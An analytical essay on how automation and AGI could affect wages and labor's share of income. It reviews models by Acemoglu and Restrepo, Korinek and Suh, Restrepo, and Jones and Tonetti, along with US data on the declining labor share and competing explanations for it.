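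Later work makes the two explanations seem more compatible. In *Automation and Rent Dissipation*, Acemoglu and Restrepo (2025) study jobs that pay more than the worker could earn elsewhere, because of a union contract, a licensing rule or an employer's decision to pay well. Economists call the extra pay a rent. Suppose a job pays $40 an hour, the worker could earn $30 elsewhere, and a machine can do the work for $35. The firm saves $5 by installing the machine, but the worker loses $10. Total output also falls by $5, because a $35 machine frees up a worker who produces only $30 elsewhere. So firms have the strongest reason to automate the jobs with the largest rents. In the model, an employer's power to hold down wages also encourages too much automation, because it makes hiring costly.

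They tested this in two ways on US data from 1980 to 2016. If automation removes the best-paid jobs open to a group of workers, the largest losses should come near the top of that group's pay range. They found the largest losses between the 70th and 95th percentiles. They also looked at which jobs the exposed groups left, using three signs that a job pays a rent: it pays more than similar workers earn in other industries or occupations, people who lose it take large pay cuts, and few people quit. Automation pushed these groups out of jobs that paid about 35 percent more than their alternatives.

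"Automation and Rent Dissipation" uses a model of how displaced workers compete with other workers to estimate that automation caused 52 percent of the growth in wage inequality between groups of workers since 1980. Ten of those 52 points come from workers losing jobs that paid more than they could earn elsewhere. Automation's cost savings raised productivity by about 3 percent over the same period, but the loss of these jobs cancelled 60 to 90 percent of that gain.

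The 52 percent figure measures gaps between workers, such as those with and without degrees, not how much income went from workers to owners. It also depends on a model that holds each job's premium over other work fixed, so it doesn't account for weaker unions or new laws that may have been shrinking those premiums at the same time. I trust the finding that automation hit well-paid jobs within exposed groups more than I trust the exact percentage. That finding is also a reason to take displacement seriously before wages fall everywhere, since people in unusually good jobs may be the first to lose income.

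### Wages on the way to full automation

Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, model automation advancing until people have no tasks left. They break work into very small pieces. Teaching economics, for instance, includes recalling a theory, preparing slides and reading students' faces. They rank the pieces by how much computing a machine needs to do them. As computing improves, machines steadily become able to do more of the pieces. Once a machine can do a piece, a unit of capital does it as well as a worker. The pieces are complements, so more of one does not easily make up for less of another.

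At first, workers are scarce. They do only the tasks that machines cannot do, and they earn more than machines. As automation advances, machines take over more tasks and workers crowd into fewer. Eventually there are more workers than those tasks require, so some return to tasks that machines can also do. From then on, a worker earns exactly what a machine earns for the same work.

This can happen well before machines can do everything. In one of Korinek and Suh's examples, each worker has ten units of capital and σ is 0.2. The wage climbs to almost seven times its original level by the time machines do about 82 percent of the tasks, then falls back to its original level when they do 91 percent. Rising wages are therefore weak evidence that automation will keep benefiting workers.

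The amount of capital in that example never changes. In reality, automation raises the return on capital, so people build more machines, and workers become scarce again relative to them. Korinek and Suh call this a race between automation and capital accumulation. If capital adjusted instantly, wages would rise with each advance until machines could do every task, and then collapse. If saving is slower, wages can collapse earlier. Once machines can do every task, no amount of saving keeps wages above the cost of having a machine do the same work. In Restrepo's 2025 model of an economy with AGI, the cost of the computing power that could replace a worker sets a similar limit on wages.

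Korinek and Suh simulated four scenarios, all of which start with machines doing 61 percent of tasks and labor receiving 66 percent of income. In each, σ is 0.5 and capital loses 10 percent of its value a year. The two AGI scenarios use the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton's 2023 estimate that AGI might be 5 to 20 years away.

| Scenario | What happens to the tasks only people can do | What happens to wages |
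|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | They shrink by 1% a year and never run out | They grow by about 2% a year |
| Baseline AGI | They run out after 20 years | They rise slightly, then collapse before year 20 |
| Aggressive AGI | They run out after 5 years | They collapse after about 3 years |
| Bout of automation | Many disappear quickly, but a long tail remains | They collapse early and start to recover around year 9 |

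Wages fall by about 64 percent and then stay flat. Output eventually grows by 18 percent a year in the AGI scenarios, so nearly all of the new income goes to capital. Nobody in the model is poor, because Korinek and Suh assume a single typical household that earns the wages and owns the machines. A household with no capital would lose about 64 percent of its income while the economy grew rapidly.

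Suppose the tasks that only people can do never run out but shrink at a steady rate. With the simulation's numbers, faster shrinkage raises wage growth until the tasks are shrinking by 9 percent a year. Between 9 and 18 percent, wages still grow, but more slowly than output, so labor's share of income heads toward zero. (Korinek and Suh write that labor's share goes to one in this range, but their production function gives zero.) Above 18 percent, wages collapse to the machine's level.

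Those limits depend heavily on saving. To reach them, households must eventually save 56 percent of output, far more than Americans save now. If they saved a steady 30 percent, capital could grow by only about 5 percent a year in the long run, and wages would collapse whenever the tasks left to humans shrank faster than that. So the model probably overstates how much automation can happen before wages collapse, at least if people don't respond to very high returns by saving much more.

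In one extension of Korinek and Suh's model, a tenth of income pays for something nobody can produce more of, such as minerals. Even under business as usual, wages then peak after about 10 years and fall to what a machine brings its owner after 25. In another extension, machines also take over research, and technology improves so quickly that wages can grow again after a collapse. Workers would still earn only what a machine brings its owner, but that amount would keep rising.

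### New tasks and what customers want

The American record from 1947 to 1987 is the best reason to expect new work to replace the old. Acemoglu and Restrepo also report that about half of employment growth between 1980 and 2015 came in occupations whose job titles or tasks had changed. But their 2019 model doesn't explain where new tasks come from, and it assumes that people do them better than machines. They acknowledge that some new tasks suit machines instead. In their earlier work, wages influence what firms invent. This gives workers some protection, because cheap labor makes it more profitable to invent tasks for people.

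New tasks have also done less to help the people who lost old ones. Robohub's *Study finds stronger links between automation and inequality* quotes Acemoglu describing a "double whammy" for low-skill workers since the 1980s, in which machines displace them while new tasks arrive more slowly and mostly go to more skilled people.

Korinek and Suh make the more basic objection that new jobs only recombine old tasks. Prompt engineering, the job of writing instructions for AI systems, looked new, but it consists of deciding what you want, drafting a request, reading the answer and trying again. A machine that can do all the old tasks can therefore do the new job too. This argument is persuasive about the eventual outcome, but firms won't necessarily hand a new job to machines as soon as it appears, even if the machines can do every part of it.

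Until then, labor's share depends on how long people keep each new task. Suppose one task in every hundred is new each year. If people do each new task for 30 years before a machine takes over, then at any time they are doing about 30 of these tasks out of every hundred. If machines take over after 3 years, people are doing only about 3. So if AI learned new tasks quickly enough, those tasks could keep appearing at the same rate as in the 1950s and still add almost nothing to labor's share.

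The simple example also has a weak point in its assumption about demand. Labor's share of income equals the share of tasks people do only because customers spend the same amount on every task. In Korinek and Suh's simulations, people start with only 39 percent of the tasks but earn 66 percent of the income. Machine work is plentiful and cheap, and since the tasks are complements, most spending goes to the scarce human ones. If customers readily replaced human work with cheap machine work, labor's share of income would instead fall faster than its share of tasks.

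Automation can also shift spending between industries, as farm machinery did when it moved spending toward factories. Acemoglu and Restrepo find that such shifts have helped workers little since 1987, because manufacturing and the services that replaced it pay out similar shares of their income in wages. AI could automate many of those services too. For workers to benefit, spending would then have to move to work that customers specifically want a person to do, and it is hard to know how much of that work there is.

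Korinek and Suh use the term "nostalgic jobs" for work that a society may keep for people even when machines could do it, such as the work of priests, judges and lawmakers. With enough of these jobs, wages in their model keep growing after full automation becomes technically possible. But it might be hard to defend keeping human judges if machines became clearly fairer, and customers may eventually be unable to tell a robot from a person. A government could also slow automation to protect wages. In Korinek and Suh's AGI scenario, workers gain a lot from this, but the economy produces less than it could, by a growing fraction.

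## What happens to wages if machines can do all work

In Korinek and Suh's simulations, workers end up earning what the same work brings in when a machine does it. Whether that is a good wage depends on how much the machine's work is worth. In *We Won't be Missed*, Restrepo (2025) considers an economy in which AI can do everything people do, and concludes that workers as a group would earn more than they did before AGI, but that their share of income would shrink toward zero. (Restrepo has advised Anthropic on economics since May 2025.)

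### Pay measured in compute

Restrepo assumes that some finite amount of compute, meaning computing capacity and the energy to run it, can do any kind of work, using robots where the job is physical. He also assumes that the amount of compute keeps growing without limit. He does not assume that AI is cheap, so firms may leave a task to people because the compute is worth more elsewhere. The first assumption covers even work that seems to need a human touch. He thinks that with enough compute, an AI therapist that knew its patients perfectly and never got tired could make up for whatever it lacked, though it might cost too much to be practical.

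He then divides work into two kinds, bottleneck and supplementary. If the amount of bottleneck work stays fixed, either output eventually stops growing or the price of that work rises without limit. His examples include producing food and energy, maintaining infrastructure, science and defense. People also value supplementary work, but the economy can keep growing with a fixed amount of it, and its price stays within bounds. He suggests crafts, hospitality, design, the work of judges and perhaps that of academic economists. These are only illustrations, since the boundary depends on what people will want in the future.

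Machines eventually do at least some of every kind of bottleneck work. Suppose they did everything except deliver goods. They would make more goods every year while the number of deliveries stayed the same, so one more delivery would become ever more valuable, until it paid to use compute for deliveries too. After this has happened for all bottleneck work, extra compute can expand everything that growth needs, and output grows as fast as compute does. In the long run, output is

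Y = A × (Q + H) + N.

Q is the economy's compute, and A is the output from one more unit of compute. H is the compute needed to replace the people who do the same work as machines. N is what other people add through supplementary work that machines don't do.

If replacing an hour of someone's work would take three units of compute, that hour adds as much to output as the compute would, so competing employers pay the price of three units for it. They won't pay more, because they could rent the compute instead. People in supplementary jobs that haven't been automated earn less than this cap, and this low pay can be the reason firms still employ them. If their pay reached the cap, firms would automate the job.

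In a hypothetical economy that makes only meals, each meal takes an hour of planning and an hour of cooking, so 100 hours of human work produce 50 meals, and workers earn half a meal an hour. After AGI arrives, a machine can make a meal with four units of compute, one for planning and three for cooking. Workers switch entirely to cooking, because an hour of cooking saves three units of compute, enough to make three quarters of a meal. Their pay rises from half a meal an hour to three quarters, even though machines can do all their work.

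| Units of compute | Meals made | Meals paid to workers | Labor share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 50 | 100% |
| 300 | 150 | 75 | 50% |
| 2,700 | 750 | 75 | 10% |
| 29,700 | 7,500 | 75 | 1% |

Labor starts at 100 percent because Restrepo's starting economy has no compute. In the last row, someone who owned 1 percent of the compute would earn about as much as all the workers together. But each unit of compute earns a quarter of a meal whether there are 300 units or 29,700. Owners as a group get richer because they have more compute. Someone who bought ten units early and never bought more would therefore earn a shrinking share of total income, just as workers do.

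Restrepo also considers AI that does scientific research, which keeps raising productivity, A. His formula implies that wages then grow, as in Korinek and Suh's version, and so do earnings per unit of compute, but labor's share of income still falls toward zero.

Workers as a group cannot lose in this model, because they could always set up a zone without AGI and produce what they produced before, so they will work in the wider economy only if it pays at least as well. The argument fails if production also needs something finite, such as land, because people in the zone would have to outbid AI companies for it. Restrepo expects the damage to be limited, since AI would help expand the supply of land and energy. In Korinek and Suh's version with scarce minerals, wages eventually fall. Restrepo adds that the combined income from wages, land and other scarce resources would still rise, though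 workers who rent their homes would share less in the income from land than those who own them.

### How fast the cap could fall

AI is getting cheaper quickly, at least on work that resembles an exam. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026), a study for the research group Epoch AI, estimates that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 model could score 75 percent on a test of PhD-level science for about $0.30 a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna scored as well for $0.0004 a question.

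Suppose the cost of using AI to do a whole job fell at the same rate. If AI could do the work for $100,000 a year, the same as the worker's salary, the annual cost would fall to about $7,700 after one year and about $600 after two. An employer would have no reason to pay a person more than the AI costs.

That calculation holds the price of everything else fixed, which is wrong if AI also makes the things the worker buys. In the meal economy, suppose planning and cooking both come to need one-thirteenth as much compute. An hour of cooking then saves one-thirteenth as much compute, but a meal also takes one-thirteenth as much to make, so the hour still pays three quarters of a meal. Progress that reduces the compute needed for all work at the same rate leaves the cap on pay unchanged, measured in what pay can buy.

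Workers lose when machines make their own work much cheaper but not the other things they buy. If only cooking becomes 13 times cheaper, the pay of a person who can only cook drops from three quarters of a meal to less than a fifth of one, while a person who can plan now earns about four fifths. Roodman and Bye's five benchmarks cover mathematics, hard sciences and games such as chess. Rent and childcare have not become 13 times cheaper each year, so people who sell skills close to those benchmarks could lose pay as the cook does.

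Other estimates of the price decline are lower. *The Price of Progress* (2025) puts it at 5- to 10-fold a year for a given benchmark level. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) finds that list prices, adjusted for capability, speed and other features, fall 71 percent a year, or a little more than threefold. Most of that decline comes from new models, since the list prices of existing ones barely fall. Zhu's *The Price of Intelligence* (2026) finds that quality-adjusted prices roughly halve each year, but that the price per completed task has stopped falling. This is because reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, use enough additional text per task to cancel the lower price per unit of text.

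The cap on wages depends more on the price of the cheapest AI that is good enough than on what buyers typically pay, which favors Roodman and Bye's approach. Even on their measure, though, the price decline slows from about 75-fold a year when AI first reaches a given score to 4.7-fold a year two years later. The economist Nils Lehr commented on their article that AI companies sell at a loss, so investors may be subsidizing part of the decline.

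The bigger omission is the parts of a job that benchmarks don't test. Another reader pointed out that finished work also takes retries, checking and a person who signs off, and expected the cost of these to fall much more slowly. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists a November 2026 test of six models on real tasks from Epoch's own work. None met Epoch's standard for an employee, not even the two that lead its index of AI capabilities.

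The cap on wages also depends on the cost of renting compute, which has not collapsed. In a June 2026 interview with Trammell and the economist Alex Imas, Patel noted that Nvidia's H100 chip cost more to rent than it had three years earlier, even though better chips had since come out. Smarter models make each hour on a chip more valuable. A 13-fold yearly fall is therefore plausible for narrow tasks whose results are easy to check, but probably much too fast for whole jobs.

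It also matters whether the cap reaches people gradually or suddenly, and Restrepo describes both extremes. If compute is scarce, firms automate work gradually, as they get enough compute to make it worthwhile, and total wages rise during the transition. If compute is plentiful but AI lacks the ability, firms automate each task as soon as AI learns it. People whose last task AI hasn't learned yet earn a premium for being scarce, and their pay drops suddenly when it does. The high rent of chips suggests a gradual transition, while the results on Epoch's own tasks suggest that many office jobs remain because AI can't do them yet. A person in such a job may be earning a temporary premium, which is a bigger worry for someone who plans to live on that wage for thirty years than for someone who already has other income.

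### Tasks that machines cannot do

Restrepo's result needs AI to be able to do every task at some finite cost. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, leave that question open, and the answer changes everything about labor's share in their model. They treat tasks as complements, or "weak links". If machines became infinitely productive at some tasks, output would grow by a factor of

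(1 ÷ (1 − s))^(σ ÷ (1 − σ)),

where s is the share of spending that goes to those tasks now and σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks. Software is about 2 percent of the US economy, so with σ at one half, infinitely good software would add only about 2 percent to output. Infinite productivity in half of all paid work, or a third of the economy, would add 18 percent at the value of σ they prefer, 0.3. This depends heavily on σ. At 0.75, output would more than triple.

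Jones and Tonetti simulate three long-run outcomes. If machines eventually do every task, capital's share of income rises to 100 percent. If 3 percent of tasks always need a person, capital's share falls to zero, because machine work becomes nearly free and all spending goes to the human tasks. If the share of human tasks shrinks toward zero without reaching it, capital's share stays near 36 percent, about its current level. Their examples of tasks likely to stay human for decades include helping a patient with dementia through a confused night and rewiring a renovated building.

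These three cases only illustrate possibilities, so the simulations are not evidence that any task will stay human forever. They are more informative about timing. If AI continues the pattern of automation in US private business, the three paths look the same for the next 75 years, and average income in 2060 is only 13 percent higher than on its current trend. If the whole economy instead automates as fast as the computer industry has, growth passes 6 percent a year by 2030 and income becomes infinite before 2060, unless some essential tasks still need people.

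The historical half of the paper is weak in one respect, because Jones and Tonetti relied on ChatGPT's research tool to measure how many tasks machines took over each year. Their baseline result is that machines have improved at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people have at theirs. If the true pace of automation was half what ChatGPT reported, that minimum drops to 0.1 percentage points. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, attributes much of the gap between economists' modest forecasts and those of AI companies to how seriously each side takes bottlenecks like these.

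Even if weak links only delay full automation, a forty-year delay covers a whole working life. Someone who expects such a delay can reasonably rely on wages, and would find machines a poor investment if their output becomes nearly free. But the gains go to people who can do the remaining tasks. A translator who loses work to AI has to become an electrician or a carer to share in them, and many other people have to change occupations at the same time.

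### Where spending goes when machine work is cheap

The economist William Baumol gave the classic reason to expect spending to move toward human work. When one industry becomes much more productive, its prices fall. An industry that cannot improve as fast must still pay enough to keep its workers from leaving, so its prices rise relative to others and it takes up more of people's spending. Farming employed about 40 percent of American workers in 1900 and employs less than 2 percent now, though farms produce far more food. Similarly, as Patel mentions in the interview, the number of transistors has grown perhaps a trillion-fold, while the share of the economy spent on computing has shrunk.

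Trammell replies that new uses can reverse this. He jokes that Moore's law could mean the value of computation halves every 18 months because people run out of uses for it. AI is a new use, and the rising rent of old chips is a sign that demand for compute may now be growing faster than supply. Baumol's argument also leaves open what will stay scarce. Wages benefit if human work stays scarce, but the same argument favors owning land or energy if those do.

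Imas, a University of Chicago professor who directs research on the economics of AGI at Google DeepMind, argues in *What will be scarce?* that human work will stay scarce because buyers will want it for its own sake. He calls this part of the economy the relational sector, which includes any work where a person's involvement is part of what the customer pays for, such as teaching, nursing, therapy, hospitality and crafts. He notes that Starbucks has the machines to do without most baristas, but is hiring more of them after years of automating its stores.

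Imas draws on research by Diego Comin, Danial Lashkari and Martí Mestieri, who found that rising incomes explain over 75 percent of the historical shift in spending between sectors, and changing prices only about a quarter. As people get richer, they want different things as well as more of the same. The richest fifth of American households spends about 4.3 times as much as the poorest fifth overall, but the gap is much wider for restaurants, entertainment and education. Imas and Graelin Mandel also asked people to bid for art prints. Being the only copy raised a print's value by 44 percent when a person had made it, but by only 21 percent when AI was involved.

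The experiment is good evidence that people care who made a picture, but weaker evidence about jobs. It measures the appeal of owning something nobody else has, and few workers can make a living from that. Nobody has yet run the equivalent test for nurses and teachers. Imas says economists lack the data, and proposes asking people how much more they would pay to keep a person in each part of a service. The industries he has in mind employ nearly 50 million Americans, but customers who now pay for a human tutor have never had the choice of a machine that taught as well.

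Trammell objects that rich people have spent more than poor people on human services since the Dark Ages, yet the share of income spent on human performers is still close to zero, even though society has become hundreds of times richer. He imagines an economist in medieval Mongolia predicting that people would soon have enough horses, yogurt and yurts and would spend any additional income on singers. Instead, people invented other things to buy. If AI speeds up such invention, machine-made goods could keep absorbing most new income. Trammell also thinks that people who never tire of what capital can provide will save the most. Over time, they would own most of the wealth, and their tastes would determine how it is spent.

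Imas accepts part of this. He claims only that the relational sector will remain a substantial part of the economy, not that labor's share will hold up. The two mostly disagree about how quickly people will tire of machine-made goods, including ones that do not exist yet, and history provides little evidence about that. Teaching and health care grew while only people could provide them, so their growth does not show whether customers wanted a person or had no alternative.

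If Imas is right, Restrepo's cap would not apply to some wages, because no amount of compute can replace a person when the customer insists on one. Those wages could grow with the economy. But the money would come largely from the owners of capital, so a private teacher's income would depend on how rich the owners were and whether they still wanted human teachers. Wages would be worth relying on for people who do this kind of work, but much less so for everyone else.

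### Comparative advantage and legal protection

Many economists respond to fears about AGI by citing David Ricardo's principle of comparative advantage, which explains why a country that is worse at producing everything still gains from trade. Suppose a unit of compute can write 100 reports or answer 20 calls in an hour, while a person can write one report or answer two calls. The machine is better at both, but each call it answers means five fewer reports, while each call the person answers means only half a report fewer. So the person answers calls, and each hour of that work frees a tenth of a unit of compute.

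An employer will pay a person at most the rent on that tenth of a unit, which is $30 an hour if a unit rents for $300 and 30 cents if it rents for $3. Comparative advantage can therefore keep people employed, but whether they can live on their wages depends on the rent of compute. Mowshowitz quotes Paul Crowley asking why anyone would employ him if AI does his work better and "for less than it costs me to eat". In Restrepo's model, the average worker's wage cannot fall that low, because workers could always go back to producing for one another. A particular worker's wage can, and the problem can spread if AI companies outbid people for land and energy.

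Restrepo also shows that comparative advantage does not reserve any bottleneck work for humans. When a small country trades with a very large one, the small country may specialize, but the large one still has to make some of everything. With vast amounts of compute, machines are in the large country's position.

Even a very low wage might not make a person worth hiring. Patel expects firms to organize production around AI systems that work thousands of times faster than people and communicate in ways people can't follow. Trammell adds that a person doing one tenth of the work might lower the speed or quality of the whole product. In the example with $3 compute, an employer who had to spend more than 30 cents an hour on supervision would not hire the person at any wage. Comparative advantage therefore gives people little reason to rely on wages once compute is abundant, though it might protect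 wages while compute is expensive.

The law can protect jobs even when machines could do them for less. Imas points out that clients pay a lawyer partly because someone has to be accountable for the advice, and because licensing rules keep out competitors. Judges and legislators have similar protection. Trammell considers these protections temporary, because political systems have changed many times and he expects the more efficient ones, including ones run by AI, to prevail.

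He may be right about the long run, but the transition could take longer than a career. A 55-year-old lawyer may retire before the rules change, while a student choosing law school today has to guess what legislators will allow in the 2050s. Licensing also raises what clients pay, which gives them a strong reason to look for an AI that the rules don't cover. A professional license is in some ways like an asset, since the income from it depends on the law continuing to recognize a claim. But unlike a shareholder, a license holder cannot sell when the rules look likely to change.

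## What the data show about labor's share of income

Labor's share of income in the United States has been falling for a quarter of a century, and most of the fall came before AI could do much office work. To find AI's effect in the data, economists have to separate it from whatever was already lowering the share. They disagree about what that was and how far the share has fallen.

### The American series and the rest of the world

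Most news reports on labor's share use a series that the Bureau of Labor Statistics has kept since 1947. The agency adds up wages, benefits and employers' payroll taxes in nonfarm businesses, plus an estimate of what self-employed people earn for their work, and divides the total by the value of what these businesses produce. Journalists often call the result labor's share of national income, but nonfarm businesses account for only about 76 percent of GDP. The series leaves out farms, government, nonprofits and the housing that homeowners provide for themselves.

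Labor's share of income fell from a peak of 66.2 percent in late 1960 to 53.7 percent in the first quarter of 2026 (Phillips, 2026, *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low*). About 10 of those 12.5 points were lost after early 2000, when the share was still 63.9 percent (Crosby, 2026, *A new low for American workers*).

Michael Barr, a governor of the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, gave an even lower figure of 52.8 percent for the second quarter of 2026 in his *Speech by Governor Barr on artificial intelligence and inequality* (2026). That figure was already out of date, because a week earlier the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026) had included revised data that imply about 53.4 percent for the second quarter and 54.0 percent for the first. The third quarter came in at 53.0 percent, the lowest in the revised series. Indeed Hiring Lab (2026),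 the research arm of the job site Indeed, reported the first-quarter figure as 54.1 percent when it originally came out. One quarter's figure has thus moved by as much as 0.6 points within months, so a new record low by a few tenths of a point means little.

In *What's Up, i.e. Down, With the Labor Share?*, on his blog econjared, the economist Jared Bernstein explains that the percentage change in labor's share is roughly the growth of hourly pay, minus inflation, minus the growth of productivity. In the year to the third quarter of 2026, hourly pay rose 4.5 percent, the prices of what businesses produce rose 4.1 percent, and output per hour rose 2.1 percent. Labor's share therefore fell by about 1.7 percent, or 0.9 percentage points.

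The latest drop in labor's share looks more like the result of a price shock than of machines replacing people. Productivity grew 2.1 percent, close to the average since 1947, but the rise in prices was unusual. In the second quarter, prices rose at an annual rate of 7 percent while hourly pay rose at 4 percent. Bernstein links the recent inflation to war.

Labor's share has also fallen elsewhere, though by less. The International Labour Organization estimates that the world figure was 52.3 percent in 2024, down 1.6 percentage points since 2004. Almost 40 percent of that fall came between 2020 and 2022. Karabarbounis (2023), in *Perspectives on the Labor Share*, estimates that the world's labor share has fallen by about 6 points since 1980, with declines in most of Europe and Asia.

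The evidence for a global decline is weaker than these numbers suggest. Germán Gutiérrez and Sophie Piton argued in 2020 that many countries' statistics on companies include housing and some self-employed people, while the American statistics do not. After removing both, they found that labor's share had fallen in the United States but stayed roughly stable in the large European economies. This difference is hard to explain by technology alone, because European firms could buy the same computers and robots as American ones.

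### How much of the fall is a matter of measurement

Labor's share depends heavily on how statisticians treat income that is not clearly either pay or a return on capital. Karabarbounis's figures from the 2019 US accounts can produce any of the following results.

| Definition | US labor share in 2019 |
|---|---|
| Employees' pay divided by GDP | 53% |
| Excluding taxes on production, and counting all income of the self-employed as capital income | 57% |
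| The same, but splitting income of the self-employed in the same proportion as everyone else's | 62% |
| The same, but counting all income of the self-employed as pay | 65% |
| The 62% definition, after subtracting depreciation | 76% |

These differences in level matter for the trend only if the disputed kinds of income have grown or shrunk.

BLS assumes that self-employed people earn the same per hour as employees in the same sector. If a plumber's earnings rise from $80,000 to $120,000 while the average employee still earns $60,000, BLS counts the entire increase as income from capital. Michael Elsby, Bart Hobijn and Ayşegül Şahin calculated in 2013 that this assumption accounted for about a third of the decline BLS had reported by then. Karabarbounis prefers to assume that the self-employed divide their income between labor and capital as other businesses do. His headline measure still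 fell by about 7 points between the Second World War and 2022.

Since the 1980s, changes to American tax law have encouraged many businesses to adopt legal forms in which profits go straight onto the owners' personal tax returns. A dentist who owns such a business may pay less tax by taking $150,000 as salary and $250,000 as profit than by taking $400,000 as salary. The national accounts then record the $250,000 as capital income, although most of it is pay for the dentist's work. Bernstein reports an estimate by the economists Owen Zidar and Eric Zwick that about a third of the decline in labor's share comes from this kind of relabeling, mostly in professional services, finance and health care. Barr also thinks reclassified income explains part of the fall, but that a downward trend remains, according to EconoTimes' *US labor share of national income falls to record low* (2026).

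The two one-third figures cannot simply be added together, because they refer to different series and periods. Removing one third of the fall since 2000 would still leave a fall of about 7 points.

**Depreciation.** Computers and software lose value faster than buildings, so depreciation has grown as their use has spread. By Karabarbounis's figures, each extra percentage point of income that goes to depreciation lowers labor's share by about three quarters of a point, even if workers receive the same part of what is left. Depreciation rose from roughly 15 to 16 percent of US GDP between 2000 and 2019, which explains about one point of the decline in labor's share. Karabarbounis still prefers the measure of income that includes depreciation, because statisticians have to estimate depreciation rather than observe it. The AI boom will make the choice of measure more important, since AI chips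 lose value quickly.

Almost all the income from housing goes to capital, so more expensive housing lowers labor's share of income in the whole economy. Rognlie found that housing accounted for the entire long-run rise in capital's net share in the G7 countries. But housing explains little of the decline in the BLS series, because BLS leaves out owner-occupied homes.

**Software and other intangibles.** Suppose $20,000 of the bakery's yearly spending on supplies goes to ordering software. If statisticians treat software as a supply, like flour, the bakery creates $400,000 of income and labor gets 60 percent. If they treat it as an investment, like an oven, the bakery creates $420,000 and labor gets 57 percent, although nobody's pay has changed. US statisticians began counting software as an investment in 1999, and research and artistic works in 2013, and revised the figures for past years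 to match. Dongya Koh, Raül Santaeulàlia-Llopis and Yu Zheng (2020) found that without these changes, labor's share would show no long-run decline.

The software adjustment mostly shows where the decline in labor's share came from, and doesn't prove that the decline is an illusion. Firms own the software and invest in it because they expect it to earn money later. Karabarbounis makes a similar point about investment in general. If an economy produces $100, pays workers $60, pays shareholders $20 and invests the other $20, labor's share is 60 percent. Leaving out the investment raises it to 75 percent, but only by ignoring wealth that belongs to the shareholders. To judge whether ownership is becoming more important, it makes more sense to count the software.

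Measurement problems have exaggerated the decline in labor's share of American income, perhaps by a third to a half. The remaining decline is still large for a ratio that economists once treated as constant.

### Competing explanations

The decline in labor's share of income has at least six serious explanations, several of which overlap. Acemoglu and Restrepo attribute the decline to automation partly because they assume competitive markets when estimating displacement. Most of the rival explanations drop that assumption.

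Karabarbounis and Neiman proposed in 2014 that cheaper equipment had reduced labor's share of income. They found that labor's share of corporate income worldwide had fallen by about 5 percentage points since 1975, while the price of investment goods had fallen by about 25 percent relative to consumer goods. Labor's share tended to fall more in countries where equipment became cheaper faster. They used this pattern to estimate an elasticity of substitution between capital and labor of 1.25, which implies that cheaper equipment explains about half of the decline in labor's share.

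The explanation works only if that elasticity is above 1. Suppose labor starts with 64 percent of income and equipment becomes 25 percent cheaper. Labor's share falls by nearly 3 points if the elasticity is 1.25, but rises by about 4 if it is 0.6, which is closer to most estimates, because firms do not buy enough extra equipment to make up for the lower price. Cheaper equipment is therefore probably not the main cause, unless the new equipment also took over tasks.

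David Autor and co-authors (2020) put more weight on dominant firms. They found in US Economic Census data for 1982 to 2012 that sales became more concentrated in all six sectors they studied, and that labor's share fell most in the industries where concentration rose most. In retailing, the four largest firms' share of sales in an average industry roughly doubled.

Autor and his colleagues found that most of the decline in labor's share of income came from sales moving to firms with low labor shares. Suppose one firm pays 70 percent of its income to workers and an equally large rival pays 40 percent, so that labor's share in their industry is 55 percent. If the rival grows to four fifths of the industry, the share falls to 46 percent, even though neither firm has changed how it divides its income. The typical firm's labor share changed little, but it should have fallen if ordinary firms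 had been replacing their own workers with machines.

Technology may still be the underlying cause. Large firms can spread the cost of software over more customers, and they may have grown because they automated well. In a thesis on American manufacturing, Traina found that the gap between what workers add to revenue and what they earn widened between 1972 and 2014. Plants with wider gaps had lower labor shares, and the gap was much more closely linked to information technology than to how few employers competed for workers.

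Simcha Barkai (2020) asked whether owners of machines gained what workers lost. He estimated the cost of capital for nonfinancial companies by multiplying the value of their equipment, buildings and software by the return investors would require on it. Between 1984 and 2014, labor's share of income fell by almost 7 percentage points, and the share that paid for capital also fell by about 7 points. Pure profit, the income left after paying for both, rose by about 13 points. He took this as a sign that firms had gained market power.

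If Barkai is right, the gains went to owners of businesses that could charge high prices, rather than to owners of machines as such. But Karabarbounis and Neiman showed in 2019 that his method also implies profits as high as today's in the 1960s and 1970s, when few economists thought American firms were unusually powerful. Much of the rise in estimated profits since 1984 comes from falling interest rates, which lower the estimated cost of capital. If investors still wanted high returns on risky business investment, Barkai's calculation wrongly counts some of those returns as profit.

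Trade could have lowered labor's share by moving the most labor-intensive parts of production abroad. Elsby, Hobijn and Şahin found that labor's share fell most in the industries where competition from imports grew most. On that basis, imports could account for 3.3 points of a 3.9-point fall in payroll's share over 25 years. Trade fits the decline of the early 2000s, when American imports from China grew quickly, better than it fits the latest one. In the Boston Fed's *Market Power, Technological Change, and the Post-pandemic Labor Share Decline* (2026), Vaishali Garga and Giovanni Olivei find that the share has fallen across many industries since the pandemic, not just in the few that face foreign competition.

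The last explanation is that workers have lost bargaining power. Anna Stansbury and Lawrence Summers estimated in 2020 that the extra pay workers received from unions, large employers and high-paying industries fell from 12 percent of companies' net output in the early 1980s to 6 percent in the 2010s, enough to account for much of the decline in labor's share. Cauvel and Pacitti go further in *Bargaining Power, Structural Change, and the Falling U.S. Labor Share* (2021), arguing that trade, technology and concentration lower labor's share mainly by making it more costly to lose a job, which leads workers to ask for less.

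Bernstein's observation about unemployment complicates this view. Before 2000, labor's share usually recovered once unemployment was low, because employers had to compete for workers, but the latest fall happened while unemployment was low. Unions and labor laws may have weakened so much that low unemployment no longer raises labor's share, but then the cost of losing a job cannot fully explain the fall.

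No study has settled how much each cause contributed. Karabarbounis thinks the most plausible causes are technological, though he acknowledges that other economists may disagree. The case for technology is strongest when it includes the rise of dominant firms, since Autor's evidence is hard to reconcile with ordinary firms automating at a steady pace. Bargaining power probably also matters, because it helps explain why Europe's experience differed. Cheaper equipment alone is the weakest explanation.

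### What AI has added so far

Labor's share had already been falling for two decades when ChatGPT came out in November 2022. The share was about 54.7 percent in the first quarter of 2024, according to BLS data, and has fallen by about 1.7 points since then. Even if AI caused all of that drop, AI would account for less than a sixth of the fall since 2000.

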